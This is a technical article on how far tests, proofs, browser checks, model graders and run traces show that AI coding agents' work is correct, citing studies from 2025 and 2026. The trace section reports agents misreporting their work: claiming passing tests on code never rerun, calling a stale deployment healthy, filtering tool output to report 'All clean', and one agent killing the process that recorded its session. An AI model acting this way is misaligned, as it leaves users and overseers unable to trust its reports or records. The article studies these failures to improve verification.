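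A mutation score gives a rough estimate of the false-pass rate. For suites that catch 55.5% of planted faults, the estimate is 44.5%, and using that figure in place of 30% lowers the 93% to about 90%. This assumes that the agent's real mistakes are about as easy to detect as the planted ones, which may not be true.

### Two suites with the same blind spot

Multiplying the odds again for a second passing suite is valid only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first suite's. Of the stronger agent's 820 passing changes, 60 are wrong. A second suite with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes would pass 722 of the correct changes and 18 of the wrong ones, raising confidence to nearly 98%. If the second suite gave the same result as the first on every change, all 60 wrong changes would pass again and confidence would stay at 93%.

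Real test suites can overlap heavily in the faults they miss. In Sion and April's experiment with planted faults, one of the three services was an equipment-lending system with 15 faults. The original agent's tests missed one of them in all five runs. So did the tests from three arrangements of a fresh agent using the same model. An agent from another provider never caught it either. Anyone who counted these passing suites as separate confirmations would have been badly overconfident that the fault was absent.

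Ron and colleagues traced some recurring errors to a shared mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions in the interceptor program depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust, and in programs from several different agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. A test suite that calculated its expected answers with the same formula would have accepted every version with this mistake.

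Using different models helps to some extent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) had groups of three and five generated programs vote on each answer. The groups achieved about 43% of the reliability gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and under 30% when one model had written the whole group. These results concern programs, and the overlap between test suites may differ. Switching providers didn't help Sion and April, because the other provider's agent caught fewer faults overall. They compared only one pair of models, so that agent may just have been the weaker tester.

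Getting the expected answers from a different source probably helps more than having a different author write the tests. A customer's worked example can expose a misreading that two agents share, because neither agent wrote the example.

### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also require something the request never mentioned. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a SWE-bench task to show Python type hints in diagrams. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't name, so a sound solution without that function fails. In another task, a program crashes on an out-of-range year, and the tests require the exact text "0-0-0" instead, which an agent could hardly guess.

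Tests that are too narrow usually come from someone who had a particular solution in mind. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) draws on 75 public tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, that needed repairs because their tests were too narrow. Agents make the same mistake. In Xu and Wu's study, 26.9% of the checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's fix would have rejected the human developer's fix. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes model-written checkers that rejected permitted forms of an answer. Some of these errors escaped notice because the models had tried out the checkers only on the kinds of solutions the checkers accepted.

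A few bad tests can block correct work, because one failure is usually enough to block a change. All 15 of the final programs in Sion and April's main experiment were correct, yet the most thorough set of independent tests would have blocked 14 of them. The harness called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed and counted as failures. After the researchers corrected this, the tests still blocked 8 of the 15 programs, although fewer than 1% of the tests rejected the reference solution. Some of the blocks came from tests that required the program to accept passwords made of characters it couldn't encode, but the specification didn't say how to handle such passwords.

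So a failure is uncertain evidence too. With the earlier illustrative figures, the suite rejects 40 correct changes and 140 wrong ones in every 1,000 from the stronger agent, so 22% of the rejected changes are correct. An agent that treats every failure as a bug in its code may damage a working solution to satisfy a bad test.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Google that flaky failures made 3.5% of its continuous integration runs fail. A large suite can reach a rate like that even if each test has a very small chance of failing at random. If each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in 20,000 runs, about 5% of the suite's runs on correct code will fail.

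Timing, random data, and leftovers from earlier tests can all make a test flaky. Berndt and colleagues studied tests that two 2024 models had written for database software, and 63% of the flaky ones were flaky because they assumed a particular order. For example, a test might request a list of users and require Ana to come before Ben, even though the database can return them in any order. The models also copied flakiness from existing tests that the researchers gave them as examples.

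It is hard to prove that a test is stable. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often doesn't contain enough information to determine whether it is flaky. Rerunning the test may not reveal this either. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026), only 62 of 137 known flaky tests showed any flakiness on different hardware, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 reruns.

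Teams usually respond to a suspicious failure by rerunning the test and accepting a pass, which can let real bugs through. Suppose a change introduces a timing bug that makes a test fail half the time. Allowing up to three attempts and accepting any pass raises the chance of missing the bug from 50% to 87.5%. It is safer to run the test repeatedly on the code from before and after the change and compare how often it fails on each version.

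## Which kinds of test give stronger evidence?

In an ordinary unit test, someone picks an input and writes down the expected answer. The methods below take the inputs, the answers or both from another source, which can keep a misunderstanding in the code from reappearing in the test.

| Method | Where the oracle comes from | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test | What a user should see | Parts that work alone but not together | Anything off the scripted route | Slow, often flaky runs |
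| Property-based test | A rule that should hold for every input | Unusual inputs nobody thought of | Errors that obey the rule | Finding a good rule and generating useful inputs |
| Metamorphic test | A rule linking the results for related inputs | Errors where nobody knows the exact answer | Errors that affect both results alike | Finding such a rule |
| Differential test | Another program, often the old version | Unintended changes | Mistakes that both programs make | Running both and sorting the differences |
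| Fuzzing | A general ban on crashes and memory errors | Crashes and security holes | Wrong answers without a crash | Computing time |
| Formal proof | A specification in precise logical form | Every violation of the specification | Errors in the specification or outside the proof | Writing the specification and the proof |

### End-to-end tests

Anthropic's Claude Code team, which has Claude write about 90% of its code, favours end-to-end tests. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends them to anyone who can focus on only one kind of test, arguing that they are hard to pass with a broken feature because "either the whole feature works or it doesn't". A unit test can pass while the feature is broken, but an end-to-end test that adds an item to a cart, pays and looks for the confirmation page passes only if every step works. When it fails, a screenshot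 of the broken payment form is more useful to an agent than "Timeout after 30 seconds".

An end-to-end test covers only the steps it runs. If the test has a shopper buy one item at full price, it won't catch a bug that lets two discount codes together bring the total below zero. An agent can also write its misunderstanding into the test, for example by checking for the wrong total.

In the essay *Agentic Verification* (2026), Osmani acknowledges that end-to-end tests are slower and flakier than unit tests, and recommends a small set for the most important user journeys. Flaky tests are a particular problem with agents, which may learn to rerun a failing test instead of fixing the code.

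### A property test, step by step

Hypothesis is a Python library for property-based testing. The example in Hypothesis' *The Encode/Decode invariant* is run-length encoding, which stores a string as a list of characters and counts, so that "110" becomes two 1s and one 0. The rule is that encoding a string and then decoding it must return the original:

```python
@given(text())
def test_decode_inverts_encode(s):
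    assert decode(encode(s)) == s
```

The library generates the strings, and nobody has to write down an expected encoding. When run on a published implementation, the test immediately found a bug that crashed the encoder on an empty string.

After fixing that, the tutorial deliberately deletes the line that resets the count to 1 when a new character begins. The test then fails on "110" because the faulty encoder counts two 1s, moves on to the 0 with the count still at 2, and records two 0s. Decoding gives "1100".

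The first failing input is often longer and messier than this. Hypothesis shrinks it by trying simpler versions and keeping those that still fail. Here is a simplified version of the process, with an invented starting point:

| Change | Input | After encoding and decoding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | zzq7 | zzqq77 | Fails, so start here |
| Drop the 7 | zzq | zzqq | Still fails, so keep it |
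| Drop a z | zq | zq | Passes, so go back |
| Drop the q | zz | zz | Passes, so go back |
| Turn each z into 1 | 11q | 11qq | Still fails, so keep it |
| Turn the q into 0 | 110 | 1100 | Still fails, so keep it |
| Turn either 1 into 0 | 010 or 100 | 010 or 100 | Passes, so stop |

The result, "110", is minimal in the sense that removing or simplifying any one character makes the failure disappear. Hypothesis ranks "001" as simpler, and that input also triggers the failure, but reaching it from "110" requires changing all three characters at once. Hypothesis also saves failing inputs and tries them first on the next run.

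The round-trip rule misses a large class of errors. If both functions returned their input unchanged, they would pass on every string without encoding anything. An encoder and decoder that implement a file format with matching mistakes would also pass, although no other program could read their files.

A rule can also be too strict. Hypothesis' *Another invariant to test for encoders* gives the example of the same rule in reverse, where the test decodes first and then encodes. A list with two entries, each for a single 0, decodes to "00", which encodes to one entry for two 0s. The lists differ, so the test fails even though the code is fine.

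Round-trip tests suit only some code. Osmani also suggests testing other rules, for example that an account balance never goes below zero, that running a migration twice has the same effect as running it once, and that an optimised function gives the same results as a simple, slow one.

### Metamorphic tests and fuzzing

A metamorphic test checks how two outputs relate, so it can be used when nobody knows the right output for any single input. For example, writing out the correct results for a search over a million products would be impractical, but adding an "under £20" filter should never bring up a product that was missing from the unfiltered search. The test runs both searches and compares the results. It would catch a filter that adds products, but it would also pass a search that always returned nothing.

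Fuzzing needs even less knowledge of the right answer. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and checks for crashes. Developers usually add sanitizers, tools that stop the program when it misuses memory, because such errors don't always cause a crash by themselves. Fuzzing is good at finding security holes but won't detect a wrong total on an invoice. It can also waste most of its runs. For example, a program that reads compressed files will reject most random data at the first check, so the fuzzer reaches the code behind that check only if it can build nearly valid files.

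### Comparing an old system with its replacement

In a migration, the old system can supply the expected answers. A differential test gives both systems the same inputs, ideally random ones or a sample of real traffic, and reports any difference. Osmani recommends normalising details that don't matter, such as whitespace, and keeping a list of approved changes. For an invented invoicing service, the first report might contain these differences:

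| Input | Old system | New system | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | Total listed before tax | Tax listed before total | Normalise, because the order of the fields has no meaning |
| £12.50 order with 15% off | £10.62 | £10.63 | Fix the new system, which rounds half-pennies differently |
| Refund of £0 | Server error | £0.00 | Approve, because the old error was a known bug |

The approval should cover only refunds of £0. An entry such as "ignore differences in refunds" would also hide a later bug that paid customers twice. Normalising carries the same risk, since stripping all whitespace would hide a fault that printed "Ann Lee" as "AnnLee".

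A differential test cannot detect an error that both systems share. If the old service charged tax on exempt goods and the agent copied that behaviour, the test would report no difference. This is often acceptable in a migration, where the aim is to keep behaviour the same. It is more serious when the second program was newly written as an independent check, because it may share the first one's mistake, as many of the interceptor programs did.

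### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can show that code meets a specification on every input the specification covers, and software checks each step of the proof. For example, AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Liang (2026) reports in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* that the work took about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months.

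Its main theorem is another round-trip property. Compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. A property test could sample only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack the library with fuzzers, without telling it about the proofs. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code every Lean program relies on. When a program requested a buffer of almost 2⁶⁴ bytes, adding 24 bytes for a header made the number wrap around, and the runtime reserved only about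 23 bytes.

The specification can also leave out something important. Functions that copied their input unchanged would satisfy the round-trip theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the output is in the right format. That takes other evidence, and Lean (2026) reports that the converted library also passed a test suite. Similarly, Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in such proofs, proved that some Rust code it had rewritten from C has no undefined behaviour, but the proof doesn't rule out the code running forever.

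A machine-checked proof also relies on the software that checks it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a string operation and its compiled code. The firm used the mismatch to "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof needed an optional feature that trusts the compiler, and Lean listed that trust among the proof's assumptions. Lean's small proof-checking core was not at fault, and the Lean team fixed the mismatch within five days. Anyone relying on a proof should therefore read its list of assumptions as well as the theorem.

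### Naming a technique in the prompt

If these methods work, naming one in an agent's prompt might be enough to improve its code. The programmer Dan Luu tested this idea in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026). He had GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, implement the compression format Zstd in Rust from its published specification. The agents had no internet access and could not see the tests that would grade them. Luu intended those tests to cover behaviour that follows fairly easily from the specification, not extreme corner cases.

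There were 26 prompt conditions. One added no testing instructions, and the others included "Use test-driven development", "Use property-based testing", several formal tools and, as a joke, "Make no mistakes". Four further conditions supplied a skill, which is a file of reusable instructions for agents. Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium reasoning effort and 80 times at a higher setting, roughly 4,800 runs in total, and compared how often agents passed every hidden test. Luu had recorded six predictions beforehand:

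| Prediction | Confidence | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development will do worse than other conditions | 55% | True |
| Formal methods will not do better | 52% | True, because agents used them badly |
| "Make no mistakes" will not beat no instructions | 95% | True; it scored slightly higher, probably by chance |
| A popular Rust testing skill will not do better | 65% | True |
| The official skill for Hegel, a property-testing library, will not do better | 65% | True |
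| Trail of Bits' property-testing skill will not do better | 55% | True |

No condition scored far above the rest, and the prompt with no testing instructions scored well above average. Agents mostly wrote their usual unit tests and made only token use of the technique they were told to use. In the differential-testing condition, none of the 160 runs produced two full implementations to compare. Agents using the formal verification tool Verus proved facts that were trivial or had little to do with the likely bugs, and some of their proofs just restated an assumption. In the fuzzing condition, only 10 of 160 runs generated structured random inputs instead of mostly invalid data. Half of those 10 found real bugs, so fuzzing could work when an agent used it properly.

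Agents repeatedly chose poor test inputs. They often got the order of a stream of bits backwards, then tested it with a sequence that reads the same in both directions. They also tested a four-stream feature with four identical streams, which would hide a bug that swapped two of them.

Agents told to use test-driven development (TDD), in which a developer writes a failing test before each piece of code, wrote twice as many tests but were more likely to miss hard cases like these. Willison (2026) recommends the prompt "Use red/green TDD" as a concise way to get better results from coding agents. Luu's experiment is evidence against using TDD to build a complicated program from scratch. The experiment has little bearing on Anthropic's narrower advice to write a failing test before fixing a known bug, because the bug itself is the hard case to test.

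A short skill that Luu had written in about two minutes scored highest. It told agents to identify likely mistakes and choose inputs on which each mistake would change the result. Agents only partly followed it. In one run, the agent correctly flagged the order of the bits as risky but tested it with a symmetrical sequence, which is the same in either order.

Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking. The main experiment covers one model and one task, although 40 runs per condition on the email protocol IMAP gave similar results. Luu also does not fully describe the methods, and excluded runs in which one theorem prover ran out of memory. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu acknowledges a bias from working at a hardware company that relied on randomised testing and had almost no hand-written tests. The results are best read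 as evidence about brief instructions, since they don't show what these techniques achieve when skilled people use them.

### How well agents write tests

Three benchmarks from 2026 measured the quality of tests. SWE Atlas, published in May by Raghavendra and colleagues, includes 90 test-writing tasks. The agent's tests had to pass on the working code, fail when a do-nothing stub replaced it, and cover every case that experts had marked as essential. The best result was 44%, from GPT-5.4 in Codex, though newer models may well do better.

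In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes incoming email. In the test, the program had already seen every message, so the correct behaviour was to do nothing. The stub also does nothing, so it passed the test. The reference test used unread messages and checked that the function marked them as read. Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents often tested what a function should do but neglected to test what it should not do and what should stay unchanged. Better models wrote fewer tests.

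*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used subtler faults, which the project's original tests had missed. In each of 291 tasks, an agent received one written requirement and a reference implementation, and wrote a set of inputs and a general check to apply to them. To count as faithful, a check had to reject a faulty version and accept both the reference and at least one other valid version.

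| Agent | Caught the faulty version | Rejected a valid version | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol would have ranked clearly first on faults caught alone, but it also rejected more valid code than GLM-5.3. The true rates of faithful checks may be even lower than measured, because a few alternative versions can't expose every unjustified requirement.

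Zhong and colleagues then repeated 100 of the tasks with the faulty version as the reference. The instructions still told agents to follow the written requirement, but many copied the code instead. Claude Opus 5's detection rate fell from 66% to 33%, and its faithful checks fell from 52% to 21%. This weakness is serious in everyday use because agents often write tests for code that may already be wrong.

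Egashira and colleagues avoided that problem in TestSuiteBench (October 2026) by giving agents a specification and no code. The best agent's test suites caught 55.5% of the planted faults, while the applications it wrote passed 92% of the reference tests on average. Egashira and colleagues overstate this contrast when they conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. At a 92% pass rate, an application with 679 reference tests, the median number, still fails about 55 of them. The planted faults were also unusually narrow, and 73% of them were caught by exactly one reference test.

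GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites were too small and missed important combinations of inputs. Letting the model run a working copy of each program to see the correct output raised its detection rate only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so uncertainty about the right answers does not explain the missed faults. More reasoning effort helped, raising the rate from 31.3% at low effort to 46.5% at very high effort. Combining the suites from three models helped less, catching 59% of the faults compared with 54% for the strongest model alone.

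In SpecGuardBench, by contrast, weak checks were usually a bigger problem than missing inputs. When Zhong and colleagues supplied inputs that exposed the faults each agent had missed, three of the four agents still missed most of them. The results of the two benchmarks probably differ because SpecGuardBench agents tested one requirement at a time, while TestSuiteBench agents had to cover a whole application.

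### Agents' own end-to-end tests

The TestSuiteBench results also bear on the Claude Code team's preference. Those tests are simple end-to-end tests that run a finished command-line program and inspect what it does, and they were not especially hard to fool. One specification required a program to generate a script for the Elvish command shell, and a planted fault made it generate one for a different shell, Zsh. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that requested the Elvish script but checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so the Zsh script passed.

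None of these studies compared end-to-end tests with other kinds of test written by the same agent, so the team may still be right about which to write first. Osmani writes from practical experience and makes no such comparison. The one measured improvement in the article, of up to 10 percentage points, came from having a separate grader check generated files against a rubric.

A developer who follows the advice still has to choose inputs that are likely to expose mistakes and check the right result. For the shop, that could mean ordering two different items with a discount code, then comparing the stored total with one calculated by hand. A test that only checked for the confirmation page would miss a wrong total.

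## What can a check in a running browser show?

A browser check tests a web application end to end by having a script or an agent operate the page. How much a pass shows depends on what the check covers, because a page can display a success message after saving the wrong data or nothing at all.

### How a program drives a browser

The check starts the application with known data and waits for it to respond. It then opens a browser, usually without a visible window, and repeatedly reads the page, acts, waits and inspects the result.

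A check can read a page in two main ways. It can search the page structure, the tree of headings, fields and buttons that the browser builds from the application's code, as a script typically does to find and click a button labelled "Save". Or it can take a screenshot and have a model interpret it. The agents tested in *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) receive only screenshots and click at pixel coordinates. The browser agent in *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) receives a screenshot with labels on the elements it can use.

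A page often keeps changing after a click while the server responds, so a check that runs immediately may reject a working application. A fixed ten-second pause would slow every run and could still be too short. Playwright, a popular library for controlling browsers, instead checks repeatedly for a condition, such as a visible message, until the condition is met or a time limit expires.

### A form that saves to the wrong server

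Consider again the feature for saving extra IP addresses. Suppose the page for a server called web-1 has a faulty form that sends the new address with the name of the next server, web-2. The page adds the address to the list on the screen and shows "Saved". In Playwright, a test might look like this:

```python
page.goto("http://localhost:3000/servers/web-1")
page.get_by_label("Extra IP address").fill("192.0.2.10")
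page.get_by_role("button", name="Save").click()
expect(page.get_by_text("Saved", exact=True)).to_be_visible()  # passes
page.reload()
expect(page.get_by_text("192.0.2.10")).to_be_visible()         # fails
```

(Without `exact=True`, the message "Unsaved changes" would also pass.) A developer could check the same form in several other ways:

| Evidence | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | The page contains "Saved" and the new address | Pass |
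| Pixels | A screenshot shows the address listed under web-1 | Pass |
| Console | The browser logged no errors | Pass |
| Network requests | The server answered the request with a success code | Pass |
| Page after a reload | The address is still listed under web-1 | Fail |
| Stored data | The database lists the address under web-1 | Fail: it is under web-2 |

A stricter network check would read the request and find "web-2" in it. But if the mistake were in the server's code, the request would look correct too.

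Reloading makes the page fetch its list from the server again, and the address disappears. The database query is needed to show whether the application saved the address elsewhere or not at all. It also shows that web-2 now has an address someone needs to remove.

A reload can also miss the error. If the code that reads addresses has the same error, web-1's page will display web-2's list and the new address will reappear. Some applications keep a copy of the data in the browser, so checking again in a fresh session is safer. The database query avoids both problems, though it can still reject a correct solution that uses a different table.

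Leftover data can also hide the error. If an earlier test had correctly saved 192.0.2.10 under web-1, the address would still be there after the reload, even if the form now saved nothing. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each test a fresh browser session and its own accounts and data. It sends payments and emails to test versions of those services, so the tests don't charge anyone, but they also don't check the settings for the live services.

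The most useful evidence depends on the fault. A screenshot can show that a menu's options are hidden behind another element, even though they are in the page structure. A console error may show why a button does nothing.

### Scripts and exploring agents

A script repeats the same actions on every run, which makes it good for detecting regressions. But it misses any problem its author didn't think to check for. If saving an address erased the server's name from the page, the test above would still pass.

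An agent exploring the application might. Wang and colleagues planted 95 defects, modelled on real bug fixes, in 20 web applications. They gave each agent a running application and up to 300 actions, but no list of what to test or what should happen. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of the defects. The same model in a simpler harness found 42.1%, and the weakest of the other models found 6.3%. (These figures don't count false alarms.)

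Most of the missed defects were in places the agents had visited. Claude Code, for instance, reached the relevant part of the screen for 94.7% of the defects. In one application, an agent clicked on a contact called Alex John, got Taylor's chat instead, and typed "Hello Taylor!" without reporting a problem. In another, an agent watched a converter turn 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420, and noted that it "works normally". Other defects appeared only after an unusual combination of actions. One "Create" button, for example, stopped working only while there was text in the search box. None of the six models in the simpler harness found defects of that type.

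The wrong-server form would probably be hard for these agents, because the symptom appears only after the user leaves or reloads the page. Claude Code found four of the eight planted defects whose symptoms appeared only on a later screen.

Exploration also varies between runs. If an agent finds a fault in one run and reports nothing in the next, it may just have taken a different route. Agents that follow written steps vary too, though their average scores apparently don't change much. When Tran and colleagues had one such agent evaluate the same 18 applications five times, the standard errors of its average scores were between one and three percentage points. However, individual verdicts can change between runs without changing the average much.

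The two methods work well together. An agent can explore first, and the developer can then turn each confirmed fault into a script that runs on every later change. Osmani also suggests giving the agent a feature map, which lists each feature from the user's point of view with the expected results. The agent can then compare the page with those results without being told every click to make.

### Anthropic's evaluator

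In Anthropic's application-building experiment, described earlier, the second agent (the evaluator) used Playwright to operate the application. It also tested the server's interface and the state of the database, then graded the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the coding agent received a detailed list of faults.

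Some of those faults would have been hard to see in a screenshot. In the video-game maker, the rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only where the user started and finished dragging. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server read "reorder" as a frame number.

According to *Harness design for long-running application development*, the full arrangement took six hours and cost $200, against 20 minutes and $9 for the single agent, but it also produced a much larger application. A later run, which produced a music program with a newer model, shows the cost of checking separately:

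| Work on the music program | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| Three rounds of evaluation | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Two rounds of further building | 1 hour 13 minutes | $42.77 |

Evaluation accounted for about 8% of the total cost, and the building after the first two evaluations cost four times as much. In the first round, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the record button captured no sound, although it switched on and off and so would have passed a check of the button alone.

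The evaluator couldn't hear the music, so its feedback was less useful on musical taste. Anthropic describes individual runs and doesn't report how many faults the evaluator missed overall. The post is therefore better evidence that this kind of checking can find serious problems than that it finds most of them.

Evidence from a larger group of models is weaker. Across the 16 models that Tran and colleagues tested, those that used the browser more while building tended to produce better applications (correlation 0.72), but this may be because more capable models do both.

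### How often model graders agree with people

Several studies, including the two benchmarks above, have compared models' verdicts on web applications with people's. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models and people judged which of two applications better met a request. In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), they judged which of two screenshots was closer to a reference design.

| Study | Question for the grader | Agreement between model and people |
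|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Did this step pass or fail? | 84.7% to 86.4% for three models, 36.1% for a fourth |
| Nukrai and colleagues | Did this short test pass, partly pass or fail? | 87.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Which application is better, or is it a tie? | 70.3% for the best model |
| *InfiniteWeb* | Which screenshot is closer to the design? | 91% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the questions differ in difficulty. People don't always agree with each other either. Pairs of reviewers in Tran and colleagues' study agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps, so the best three models came close to human consistency. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, did worse than a coin toss. It cost about 9 cents per test, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the savings don't help if its verdicts are usually wrong. A team should compare its own grader's verdicts with people's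 on a sample of applications before relying on it.

The reviewers in that study performed every step themselves, whereas those in Nukrai and colleagues' study mostly judged from the browser agent's own screenshots and recorded actions. When that evidence was enough, they agreed with the agent 95.0% of the time. In the 39 cases where they had to open the application, they agreed only 38.5% of the time. These were the unclear cases, so the low figure isn't typical, but the high one probably overstates the agent's accuracy. Someone looking at an agent's screenshots can catch a misreading but may not notice a fault on a page the agent never opened.

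False passes were still fairly common. People marked 62 of the 300 tests as failures, and the agent gave seven of those a full pass and another seven partial credit. It failed only four of the 212 tests that people passed.

Li and colleagues found two other typical errors. One was reading requests too literally, as when graders rejected a rating labelled "Presentation" because the request called it "Demonstration". The other was blaming the application for the agent's own failure to operate it. On a separate set of 502 narrow tasks, a browsing agent wrongly reported about 30% of the feasible ones as impossible. GPT-4.1, which read only the code, made that mistake on 10% of the feasible tasks, but it more often approved features that didn't work. Both were right on 75.1% of the tasks. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

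Screenshots alone are much better evidence of appearance than of function. When Li and colleagues gave models only a picture of each application's opening page, their agreement with experts was about 60%. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (2025) tested 49 applications and found that scores from an agent that operated them tracked human assessments closely, while scores based on code or appearance alone did not.

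The choice of grader also affects the scores. When Nukrai and colleagues regraded the same work with four models, the average score ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, but the ranking of the coding agents barely changed. One grader's scores can therefore be useful for comparing agents even if they are a poor measure of how many features work.

The tests also left out dragging, hovering, sliders and keyboard navigation, because the browser agent could not handle them reliably. The agreement figure therefore covers clicking and typing, and a similar check on the music program would not have revealed that users could not drag its clips.

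### Accessibility, taste and time

An application can pass every mouse-driven check and still be unusable for someone who relies on a keyboard. *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) tested agents on 121 accessibility problems that human reviewers had confirmed. GPT-5.5 reported 85% of the keyboard problems when given the exact element and the rule to check, but 30% when given only the general category. For focus problems, such as a missing outline around the selected element, the rate fell from 81% to 10%.

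Doubling the number of actions made little consistent difference, but better evidence helped. Chen and colleagues wrote a probe that pressed Tab repeatedly and recorded which controls it reached. With those observations, GPT-5.2 detected 67% of keyboard-navigation problems, up from 10%, and fewer of its reports were wrong. For this kind of fault, it makes sense to have a script collect the evidence and an agent interpret it.

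Visual taste is harder to check because there may be no agreed right answer. For website design, Anthropic gave its evaluator written criteria for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, plus scored examples that reflected the author's preferences. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but the author sometimes preferred a middle version to the last. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" also pushed the designs towards a similar look. An evaluator like this can apply a team's stated preferences, but a high score doesn't mean users will like the page.

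A single browser session is also unlikely to reveal faults that appear only with many users, large amounts of data, or after a long time. The form for IP addresses could work in a test and still lose an address when two administrators save at once, or become unusably slow with 10,000 servers on the list. Finding those faults takes simultaneous sessions and realistic amounts of data. To check that the application logs people out after an hour, a test has to wait that long or change the clock. A slow memory leak may appear only after days of monitoring.

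## What does the record of a run add to its result?

The result of a run shows only whether it passed. A developer can read the trace, the full record of the run, to find out whether the agent ran the checks it mentions, why a failed run went wrong, and whether a pass came from luck or a faulty eval.

### Inside a trace

Monitoring software usually stores the messages, tool calls and outputs in a trace as spans. A span records one step, with its start time, its duration and details such as the model's name or an error code. Spans nest, so the span for a whole run contains a span for each model call and each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, gives these steps common names, such as "chat" for a model call. Here is an invented, simplified trace of an agent fixing the empty-password login:

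```
start  length  step
00:00  87s     invoke_agent login-fixer
00:00   9s       chat example-model
00:09  <1s       execute_tool read_file   src/auth/login.py
00:09  40s       chat example-model
00:49  <1s       execute_tool edit_file   src/auth/login.py
00:49   5s       chat example-model
00:54  11s       execute_tool bash        pytest tests/auth: 2 passed
01:05  14s       chat example-model
01:19  <1s       execute_tool edit_file   src/auth/login.py
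01:19   8s       chat example-model       "Both tests pass. Login fixed."
```

Both tests passed, but the agent then edited the file again and never reran them, so nothing in the trace shows that the submitted version works.

A team needs the commands' output as well as their names and times. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording the messages sent to and from the model is optional, and software may shorten them. The conventions also warn that these messages are likely to contain sensitive data.

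The harness should write the trace where the agent can't interfere with it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that counted as solved even though the agent had killed the process recording its session.

### Did the claimed check run?

To confirm a claim such as "the tests pass", someone has to find the command in the trace, check that it ran on the final version of the code, and read its output. A script can do part of this by comparing the time of the last edit with the time of the last test run, but it may miss edits made through shell commands.

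Claims about an agent's work often fail when checked against the record of the run. In *AgentSWE*, six reports on newly built agents contradicted the record. Four of them contained assurances about code that had never run in its final form.

Sometimes an agent runs a real check, but on a different version of the code from the one it reports on. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check's output showed an older commit, and the old process was still running.

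The output may also support less than the agent claims. Another agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, but kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". That left a line showing that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". Biome can print the same line after finding errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

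A third agent was repairing a plugin that hung at startup. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the real client, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next try. The trace is evidence only that the test passed, which doesn't establish that the plugin works.

### Why did the run fail?

When a trial fails, the trace can help show whether the agent made a mistake, the grader rejected a valid solution, or something in the environment blocked the work.

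*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles, such as read-only source code, to otherwise solvable repair tasks. When a task needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% they carried on until they reached the run's limit. An agent that gives up at the first error and one that spends 70 steps trying to write to a locked folder both fail, but they need different remedies. For the second kind of failure, adding a tool for requesting human help cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%.

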